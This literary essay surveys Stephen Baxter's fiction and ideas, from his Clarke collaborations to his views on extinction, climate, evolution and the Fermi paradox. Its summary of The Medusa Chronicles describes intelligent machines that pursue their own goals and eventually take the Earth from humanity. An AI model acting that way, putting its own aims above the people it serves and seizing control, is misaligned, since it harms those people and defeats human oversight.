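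Clarke was in his eighties and had post-polio syndrome, and according to Baxter he didn't always have the strength to carry out his ideas alone. This makes it hard to say what each man contributed to the finished books. Baxter did notice some of Clarke's old interests returning. The dangerous sun in their novel *Sunstorm*, for example, goes back to Clarke's story "Rescue Party" (1946), and Baxter wondered whether it faintly echoed Clarke's boyhood as a farmer's son in Somerset, dependent on the sun.

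Many critics had come to expect little from Clarke's collaborations. Nicholls and Clute say that critics found some of them disappointing and even reviled them, but add that it was gallant of Clarke to make the effort at all. Reviewing *The Light of Other Days*, Sauve jokes that most reviewers had independently arrived at a "Clarke Collaboration Theorem", which held that "all Clarke collaborations suck". His evidence included Gregory Benford's sequel to *The City and the Stars* and Gentry Lee's sequels to *Rendezvous with Rama*. Sauve thought *The Light of Other Days* refuted the theorem, but also called it "rather pathetic in terms of literary value".

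In his Ansible review of *The Light of Other Days*, David Langford called the novel "probably the best of all Clarke's collaborations to date" and better than any novel Clarke had written alone in at least a decade, though he conceded that some readers might think this wasn't saying much. Baxter sometimes seemed to him "eerily able to channel Clarke", and Langford couldn't tell which of them had written certain flourishes. His main criticism was that the characters spend much of their time as mouthpieces or viewpoints for the next global development. Baxter had praised Clarke for telling Stapledon's kind of story through people, but by Langford's account the use of characters was the main weakness of their first novel together.

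### *The Light of Other Days*

The novel is about a machine called the WormCam. It finds a natural wormhole, a tiny shortcut between two points in space, and holds it open wide enough to look through. Hiram Patterson, an unscrupulous entrepreneur, finances the machine as a way to see distant places instantly. His son David, a physicist, then adapts it to look into the past.

Once everyone can buy a WormCam, privacy ends. Public figures fall because they can't hide their misdeeds, investigators review old crimes, and the accepted version of history collapses. Some people hide from the cameras in special clothing. Others find the present intolerable and spend their time compulsively watching the past. Astronomers have already discovered Wormwood, an asteroid that will hit the Earth with deadly force in five hundred years.

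Other writers had used the same device, and Langford compares the effects they imagined. In T. L. Sherred's "E for Effort" (1947), the military starts a war before anyone can expose its secrets. Isaac Asimov's "The Dead Past" (1956) ends in horror at the loss of privacy. In Damon Knight's "I See You" (1976), people who can hide nothing eventually live without guilt or shame. Langford thinks Clarke and Baxter generally follow Knight. Their novel allows for a great deal of damage, but its people adapt, the young most of all. The Kirkus review of *The Light of Other Days* describes how Mary, the half-sister of Patterson's other son, Bobby, puts a wormhole and a computer in her own head so that she can share thoughts instantly with anyone who has done the same. These people call themselves the Joined, and they are becoming a collective intelligence.

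The Joined resemble the telepathic worlds of *Star Maker* and the children of *Childhood's End*, but their union has a mechanism and an inventor. At the end of the book, people of the future use the WormCam to recover the dead, copying their bodies and memories out of the past. Langford saw the same difference in this ending, which he found close to transcendence but "more rational, more Baxterian" than the unknowable change in *Childhood's End*.

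*The Light of Other Days* came out a year before Clarke sent the letter, and its ending is close to the second method that Baxter later rejected. The dead return with their real memories, so they aren't living false, perfected lives, but what they suffered the first time still happened. The novel presents their return as good news. By the time he planned *Transcendent*, Baxter thought that bringing people back could not make up for what they had suffered.

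### The Firstborn

The three later novels with Clarke, *Time's Eye* (2004), *Sunstorm* (2005) and *Firstborn* (2007), form the Time Odyssey series. They reverse the premise of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which ancient aliens use a black monolith to start apes on the way to becoming human. The ancient aliens of the Time Odyssey, called the Firstborn, want to eliminate us.

The Firstborn were among the earliest minds in the universe. They destroy young civilisations before they can grow and use up too much of the universe's limited supply of usable energy, so that more remains for the minds of the far future. In *Time's Eye* they assemble a patchwork Earth from different periods of history, where the armies of Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan meet soldiers from 2037. In *Sunstorm* they use the sun to attack the real Earth, and humanity builds a vast shield in space to survive.

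This motive gives species on different planets something to compete for, which was missing from the Darwinian view of aliens that Baxter found in Wells. If the universe has a single stock of energy, everyone in it is a rival, however far apart they live. The reasoning has a weakness, because stars pour their energy into space whether or not anyone uses it. Killing those nearby therefore saves little unless the killers can store the energy that would otherwise be wasted.

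The Firstborn are also a colder version of Stapledon's Star Maker. Both treat lesser beings as expendable for a larger purpose. The humans of the Time Odyssey fight the Firstborn instead of worshipping them as Stapledon's narrator worships the Star Maker.

The change from Clarke's helpful aliens to murderous ones may not have come from Baxter, even though humanity fares very badly in his Xeelee Sequence. Clarke's last novel, *The Last Theorem* (2008), which he began alone and handed over to Frederik Pohl, also has aliens who plan to exterminate humanity, so Clarke may have become interested in the idea himself.

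### *The Medusa Chronicles*

After Clarke's death, Baxter returned to his work in *The Medusa Chronicles* (2016), written with the British novelist Alastair Reynolds. The book continues "A Meeting with Medusa", Clarke's 1971 novella about Howard Falcon, who descends by balloon into the clouds of Jupiter and meets living creatures the size of whales or larger. Clarke reveals at the end that Falcon is half machine, rebuilt after an accident, and closes with the thought that both humans and machines will need him in the troubled centuries ahead.

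Reynolds had loved an illustrated serial of the story as a boy. He suggested a sequel during an email exchange, perhaps as a joke. Baxter reread the novella and saw within half an hour that it had enough material for a novel. Baxter told Lightspeed that Clarke's last line had made Reynolds wonder what the troubles it mentions would be.

In *The Medusa Chronicles*, humans need helium-3 to fuel fusion reactors. Jupiter has plenty of it but is too hostile for people, so they send intelligent machines to run floating factories there. The machines begin to pursue their own goals, exploring the planet's interior and making contact with what lives in it. Their conflict with humanity grows over centuries, with Falcon caught between the two sides, and eventually the machines take the Earth. Clarke had already written in his novella that creatures of metal must one day replace creatures of carbon,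 but he didn't describe how humans would react.

One of Baxter's two reasons for calling the setting an alternate history is that Clarke had people exploring Jupiter before 2100. That seemed possible in 1971, but Baxter saw no way to meet that date starting from 2016. He and Reynolds therefore changed the past so that an asteroid threatens the Earth in the 1960s, astronauts deflect it with the rockets meant for the Moon, and grateful governments pay for a much larger space programme.

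The other reason is that Baxter thinks Clarke expected big single computers with personalities, like HAL in *2001*, and didn't foresee the internet, which Baxter described as lots of dumb machines connected into one smart network. The robots in the novel accordingly have bodies and characters of their own, in a world with advanced spacecraft and comparatively primitive computers. Baxter said this in 2016. Ten years later, many people talk every day to computers that answer with a recognisable personality, so Clarke's 1971 guess looks less mistaken than it did when Baxter and Reynolds built a history around it.

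## What does Baxter say about intelligence, evolution and extinction?

Baxter has killed off humanity in several novels, but in interviews he usually sounds fairly cheerful about its prospects. When the reviewer Tanya Brown asked him in 1999 why his recent books had become more pessimistic, he replied that he wasn't sure he had changed, and that "optimism and pessimism are a question of timescale" (*About the Author*, Stephen Baxter's official website).

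### A question of timescale

Baxter explained that it would surely be pessimistic to say mankind would be extinct in five years. If he said five million years, people might call him an optimist, until they remembered that the universe will last trillions of times longer, and perhaps forever. If the whole history of such a universe took one year, five million years would last about thirty millionths of a second.

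The timeline of the Xeelee Sequence in *The Works of Stephen Baxter* follows the same pattern. Humans begin fighting the Xeelee in AD 12,659 and conquer the centre of the galaxy in AD 24,973. Their power peaks around AD 500,000, and the Xeelee defeat and imprison them around AD 1,000,000. Baxter says our species is now about a hundred thousand years old, so humanity's power grows for five times as long as the species has existed so far. But the timeline continues for five billion years, and the million years from now to the defeat are 0.02 per cent of it.

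The Xeelee don't last either, because they are losing a much older war against the photino birds, dark-matter creatures that live inside stars and make them age too fast. From about AD 4,000,000 the Xeelee leave through the Ring, an escape route they have spent billions of years building. After AD 10,000,000 almost all life made of ordinary matter is extinct. Most of the last humans survive on an Earth shifted in time, long after the Xeelee have gone.

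Baxter is right that a forecast sounds hopeful or gloomy depending on what one compares it with, but the lifespan of the universe is an odd choice. It is like calling a woman who dies at ninety unlucky because the Alps will outlast her. If the universe lasts forever, any finite future is vanishingly short beside it, and five billion years of human history would be as gloomy a prospect as five years.

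He suggested a better measure in the same interview. Turning forty had given him "a huge stab of pessimism", and he got through it by deciding that some things matter more than an individual. He applied this idea to a whole species in *Manifold: Time* (1999), where humanity is doomed but sacrifices itself to remake the universe as a better home for later races, "our metaphorical children".

In the same novel, a man called Taine presents the hero, Reid Malenfant, with a well-known argument that humanity will die out soon. If about a hundred billion people have lived so far, and you are equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live, then the chance that you are among the first twentieth of them is only one in twenty. The final total is therefore probably below two trillion. Taine's think tank estimates that humanity has 200 years left.

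David Langford objected that any future with humans in it requires somebody to be alive now. When he asked Baxter about the argument he was disputing, he learned that Baxter didn't take it seriously. Baxter will build a plot on reasoning he rejects, so his plots alone are poor evidence of what he believes.

### The bottleneck

Baxter does worry about the nearer future. In 1999 he thought the trends in population, food production and water use were all going the wrong way, and said, "The next century is probably the bottleneck." If people got through it and began to reach beyond the Earth, he saw no limit to what might follow. In his Xeelee Sequence, by contrast, humanity survives its early troubles and meets its limit much later.

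By 2005 Baxter considered climate change "surely our greatest near-future threat". In his essay on the origin of the Destiny's Children series, he complained that the debate veered between denial and helpless lists of disasters, so in the near-future part of *Transcendent* he tried to work out how the world could give up oil by 2047. He drew on Ulgham, the Northumberland village where he was renting a house. It had once supported itself by farming, but by then had only a pub, and everyone travelled to work, school and the shops. He thought people would have to live more locally again and use modern communications to bring work and school to them. He admitted that his 2047 was utopian, since it depended on "wise leadership from the US".

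Baxter told Lightspeed in 2016 that climate change, migration and resource depletion all needed global action. He thought the United Nations' climate initiatives were imperfect but entirely in the right direction. His interviewer reminded him of an earlier warning that if we get the next few decades wrong, "our descendants, if there are any, might not forgive us". Baxter stood by it, then called himself "fundamentally an optimist".

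His main reason is that the nuclear war he expected never came. He said people his age grew up assuming that the bombs would fall before they were old, and that they would never see a tree they had planted fully grown. Since we survived that, he thought we could probably "muddle our way through" the climate crisis too.

He gave the same reason in September 2023, when Suffolk Libraries asked him how artificial intelligence would develop. He called the talk about it "the latest doom-soon scenario" and said he could see hugely valuable uses for the technology, such as modelling the climate, which he considered a much more urgent problem. He admitted he might be "a naive optimist". He was answering a general question in a short interview about a novel, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

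Escaping one disaster is fairly weak evidence that we will escape the next. Few people would have survived an all-out nuclear war in the 1960s, so those who can look back on the danger will almost always find that the world survived. Nuclear war also required somebody to start it, whereas the climate gets worse if everyone carries on as before. Baxter's example does show that people can live with the risk of a disaster for decades without causing it.

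Baxter's longer-term remedy is to use space. He told Palmer that we "must" become a spacefaring race, because energy generation and mining are disfiguring the Earth and could be done elsewhere. That would leave the planet to host "the only biosphere we know of" while civilisation kept growing. He said the alternative could be awful and pointed to Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, a book about past societies that failed. In 2016 he added that people scattered around the solar system would serve as "safety caches", so that no single event could destroy everyone.

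He also doubts this will happen quickly. In 1999 he dismissed the International Space Station as "a total waste of time" and wanted a Moon base instead, where astronauts could learn to live off the land. In 2016 he said we would be lucky to get people to Mars by 2099. By that estimate, the century of the bottleneck will be nearly over before anybody settles another planet. Power stations and mines in space might come sooner, since machines could run them, but people will have to solve most of the climate problem on Earth.

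Baxter's non-fiction book *Deep Future* (2001) covers similar topics. His official website calls it a portrait of the destiny of mankind, "fact, not fiction". The blurb in World of Books' *Deep Future by Stephen Baxter* makes stronger claims than he usually does in interviews, describing "a galaxy we simply must inherit in order to survive", along with black hole mining and genetically modified squid in space.

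In the SF Encyclopedia, Clute calls Baxter a pessimist only in the sense that Baxter doubts humanity will triumph. That is compatible with Baxter's optimism, which is mostly about humanity getting through the next century or so.

### Losing intelligence

Baxter visited Australia in 1999 for a science fiction convention and met a kangaroo in a nature park north of Melbourne. Its hind legs struck him as an alternative piece of engineering, like an invented alien's. He knew that Australian animals had evolved differently because the continent had been isolated for so long. Seeing one up close gave him "a wonderful sense of deep time", and one result was *Evolution* (2002).

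The novel runs from early mammals 65 million years ago to our descendants 500 million years from now, according to Vector. Human civilisation takes up a short stretch in the middle. Afterwards our descendants lose their intelligence and eventually die out.

Baxter told Palmer that he read extensively for the book, went to a conference on human evolution and had evolutionary biologists check the manuscript. He admitted a bias towards physical explanations. He would rather ask how much energy a hominid (a member of the human family, living or extinct) had to find each day than speculate about its intentions.

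That approach makes the loss of intelligence easier to understand. A human brain is about two per cent of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. An animal with such a brain has to find a lot of extra food, and natural selection will favour the brain only as long as its benefits outweigh that need. If conditions change so that a smaller-brained animal does just as well on less food, its descendants will tend to take over. Cave fish have lost their eyes in much the same way. Clute calls the book's future "Devolution", and thinks Baxter argued it more closely than Wells did in *The Time Machine*. Biologically, though, the change isn't a reversal, and the later primates may be as well adapted to their world as we are to ours.

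Seddon (2008), in *Evolution, by Stephen Baxter (2002)*, thought that comparisons with Stapledon's *Last and First Men* were misplaced, because Baxter was mainly interested in how human bodies and societies develop, and Stapledon in culture and philosophy. Baxter and Stapledon also disagree about whether evolution tends to produce minds. Stapledon's humanity passes through eighteen species, and high intelligence keeps coming back. In *Evolution*, it develops once in our line, which lacks it for most of its history.

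### Drones and child soldiers

While drafting *Evolution*, Baxter proposed a series of three novels about other ways humanity might evolve. He wanted to call it "Homo Superior", but his American publisher's marketing people feared that Midwestern readers would think it had something to do with homosexuality, so it became Destiny's Children. *Coalescent* (2003) is about what Baxter called "our future as drones", and *Exultant* (2004) is about "our future as child soldiers". The third novel, *Transcendent*, has a mass mind that tries to redeem the past.

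In *Coalescent*, a present-day Englishman called George Poole discovers a human hive in the catacombs of Rome, where it has survived since the fall of the western Empire. Baxter got the idea from a speculative conference paper that described the Catholic Church as a hive. In a biological hive, daughters give up having young and help to raise their mother's. This can make genetic sense, because a woman shares on average half her genes with a full sister, the same proportion as with her own child. If she can help her mother raise three extra babies in the time it would take to raise two of her own, more of her genes reach the next generation.

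The Church fits this biological description badly, much worse than Baxter's fictional hive does. Priests and nuns give up having children, but not to raise their mothers' babies, and the Church recruits from thousands of unrelated families.

He was also reading about emergence, in which many individuals following simple rules produce large patterns that none of them intended. Ant colonies work this way, and he thought traffic jams and the economy, which he called "mass, mindless systems", did too. So a human hive doesn't need a shared consciousness. Its members can be as clever as anyone else and still serve a mindless system that none of them controls.

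*Exultant* is set about 25,000 years from now, during humanity's war with the Xeelee for the galaxy. Baxter wondered how such a war could be fought, and reasoned that even with faster-than-light ships, battles along fronts thousands of light years long would last thousands of years. A war that long would become an evolutionary pressure, and he suggested that "the ultimate form of humanity would be the child soldier".

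On Baxter's timeline, a little over 12,300 years pass between the first hostilities with the Xeelee and the conquest of the galactic centre. That is long enough for some human evolution, since the ability to digest milk as an adult spread through much of Europe in less time. But selection works only through people who have children, so a war that killed soldiers in their teens would favour those who matured and bred very early. It wouldn't necessarily favour the best fighters, unless whoever ran the war chose which soldiers could breed.

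Baxter doesn't admire this future. He said in the same essay that he is anti-war and very suspicious of leaders who use fear to control people. He took one military leader's speech straight from Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, for *Resplendent* (2006), the story collection that completes the series. But he also responds to stories of heroism and ingenuity under pressure. In the Churchill War Rooms in London he saw a map of the world covered in pin marks, and thought that if people had managed a global war with 1940s technology, they might manage a galactic one.

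### The silent sky

When Palmer asked in 2005 whether there was other intelligence in the universe, Baxter said his gut feeling was that it would be absurd to imagine a universe with no minds except ours. But he was "pretty sure" there was no civilisation like ours on this side of the galaxy's core, because people had been looking hard. He concluded that other minds exist but must be very strange, "perhaps with supremely different goals to us".

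The lack of detected signals doesn't rule out a civilisation like ours quite near to us, because present-day telescopes couldn't pick up our own everyday radio signals from more than a few light years away. The silence is better evidence against civilisations that have spread across the galaxy or are trying to attract attention, but it leaves room for minds that want to do neither, which is the sort Baxter expects.

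In 2008 Baxter joined the SETI Post-Detection Taskgroup, which deals with what should happen if somebody detects a signal. His official website lists scientific protocols and the handling of news among the group's responsibilities.

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the galaxy seems old and large enough to be full of visible aliens, yet we see none. Baxter gave it a different answer in each of the three *Manifold* novels, which put the same characters into parallel universes. In *Time* we are alone. He found the thought of mankind growing old alone in a dying universe "pretty desolating". In *Space* (2000) there are plenty of aliens, but some recurring catastrophe knocks everyone "back down to pond life" before they can get very far. In *Origin* (2001) the aliens exist but are hiding.

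The series grew from a story he drafted in 1987 about aliens who crossed the galaxy by teleport but had little other advanced technology. Years later he asked himself why nobody in that universe had invented anything better, and realised he was working on the Fermi paradox. Clute writes that the novels explore the paradox "almost frenziedly" and never reach an answer that humans could understand. Baxter told ShadowDance in 2008 that new radio astronomy and planet-finding telescopes might provide a real answer by the end of this century.

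Baxter (2001) also addressed the paradox outside fiction, in *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, a paper for the British Interplanetary Society's journal. It considers whether we might be living in an artificial universe designed to look empty. Baxter estimated how much energy this illusion would take. A civilisation that could use the energy of an entire galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation. But if humans spread out over about a hundred light years and stayed in touch with one another, no conceivable machine could produce a perfect simulation.

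This suggests that we could test the idea by exploring until the illusion fails. The test has two weaknesses. The limit applies only to perfect simulations, and the designers might manage with one that used less energy by filling in detail only where somebody was looking. Baxter also had to calculate the energy required from the physics we observe, but if our universe is an illusion, the physics outside it could be different.

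In *Where Was Everybody?* (2012), Baxter returned to Stapledon, who died in 1950, the year the Fermi paradox was formulated, and probably never heard of it. *Last and First Men* still contains two of the standard answers, that life and mind are rare in the galaxy and that the distances between stars are too great to cross. *Star Maker* is harder to defend, because in it travel between the stars transforms the cosmos about ten billion years after our time, in a universe about 200 billion years old. Baxter noted that a critic might say this makes ours a special epoch, just before everything changes. That criticism assumes we should expect to live at a typical moment in history. The argument for early extinction, which Baxter told Langford he didn't take seriously, rests on a similar assumption.

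### Gods, aliens and lost relatives

Baxter told ShadowDance that he became interested in the human past when he learned how recently the other hominids had died out. The Neanderthals disappeared perhaps 30,000 years ago, he said, and some species in Indonesia perhaps more recently. Our ancestors lived among many other kinds of human, and now we are the only kind, which he considered unusual because there are many species of dolphin and whale. This led him to the idea "that we long for the Other - God, or the alien", because we are lonely and don't know why.

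The science behind this has changed a little since 2008. Researchers now think the Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago and the small hominids of the Indonesian island of Flores about 50,000 years ago. Most people alive today also carry some Neanderthal DNA, so the separation between Neanderthals and modern humans was less complete than it seemed in 2008.

The larger difficulty is explaining how people could long for a species they had never heard of. The longing would have to be inherited, which would have happened only if seeking out other hominids had helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Some clearly did meet other hominids and have children with them. But people may imagine gods and aliens simply because they are used to dealing with other human minds. Baxter fairly described the idea as good material for science fiction.

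In the 2005 essay, he traced the same interest to his childhood. Though he had lapsed, he thought his Catholic upbringing was "maybe the deepest input of all" into Destiny's Children. He wrote that the culture a person is born into matters much more than the books or films interviewers expect a writer to name as influences. He described the Xeelee Sequence as "a war in heaven, with we humans caught in the middle", and thought the three Destiny's Children novels could be read as searches for a vanished God.

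Baxter then compared the Fermi paradox with a much older problem, the silence of God. The philosopher Bertrand Russell once said that if God called him to account for his atheism, he would ask why God had made the evidence for His existence so poor. Baxter thought SETI enthusiasts' picture of a universe dominated by superior but invisible minds was not so different from the Christian one. Even if every religion is wrong, he suggested, thinking about God may have been "a vast practice run" for dealing with "the real gods out there".

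The comparison explains why the two silences feel alike, but God's is more puzzling. Christians believe that God loves them and wants them to know Him, whereas aliens with very different goals might have no interest in us.

Both explanations can be true, since one is about why people in general long for company and the other is about why Baxter writes about it. The explanation based on his upbringing has much better support, because he can point to elements of the books that came from it, including the hive in Rome.

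### The novels since 2021

In several of Baxter's recent novels, humans have to worry that others might be watching them. In *Galaxias* (2021), something removes the sun for twenty-four hours. The characters come to suspect a living intelligence on the scale of the galaxy, which may be warning humans that they are too immature to be allowed to move freely through it. They eventually begin a project, lasting thousands of years, to move the solar system out of the galaxy.

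*Creation Node* (2023) began with a line in an old book by the astronomer Carl Sagan about the idea that the universe had no beginning and might contain infinitely old places. Baxter told Suffolk Libraries that this made him wonder who might live somewhere that old and what they might want. In the novel, set in 2255, people from a damaged Earth find a huge structure with a message at the edge of the solar system, and conservative factions may mishandle it, with fatal results.

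In *Fortress Sol* (2024), humanity has to hide from the rest of the universe. The phrase "Fortress Sol" also occurs in Norman Spinrad's *The Solarians* (1966), which Baxter discussed in a 2005 essay on stories about the sun. Spinrad's humans use the solar system as a trap rather than a hiding place, luring an enemy fleet into it and destroying the fleet by making the sun explode.

Clute thinks the "playground of Baxter's earlier fiction is closing", and that Baxter is closing it himself, with good reason. Baxter would probably resist being called gloomy. In 2023 he said that science fiction "doesn't have to be gloomy" and gave the example of his two *World Engines* novels (2019 and 2020). In them, the Earth faces a planetary collision in a few thousand years, and nearly everyone has given up. A teenager, Deirdra, refuses to, and over her lifetime she finds a way to save the Earth. Baxter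 said she had been popular with younger readers.

In Stephen Baxter's latest novel, *Hearthspace* (September 2025), people have left the Earth far behind and settled many worlds around a "dark matter star" much larger than the sun. According to the synopsis on Baxter's website, the threat to them is "an age-old scourge of humanity itself".
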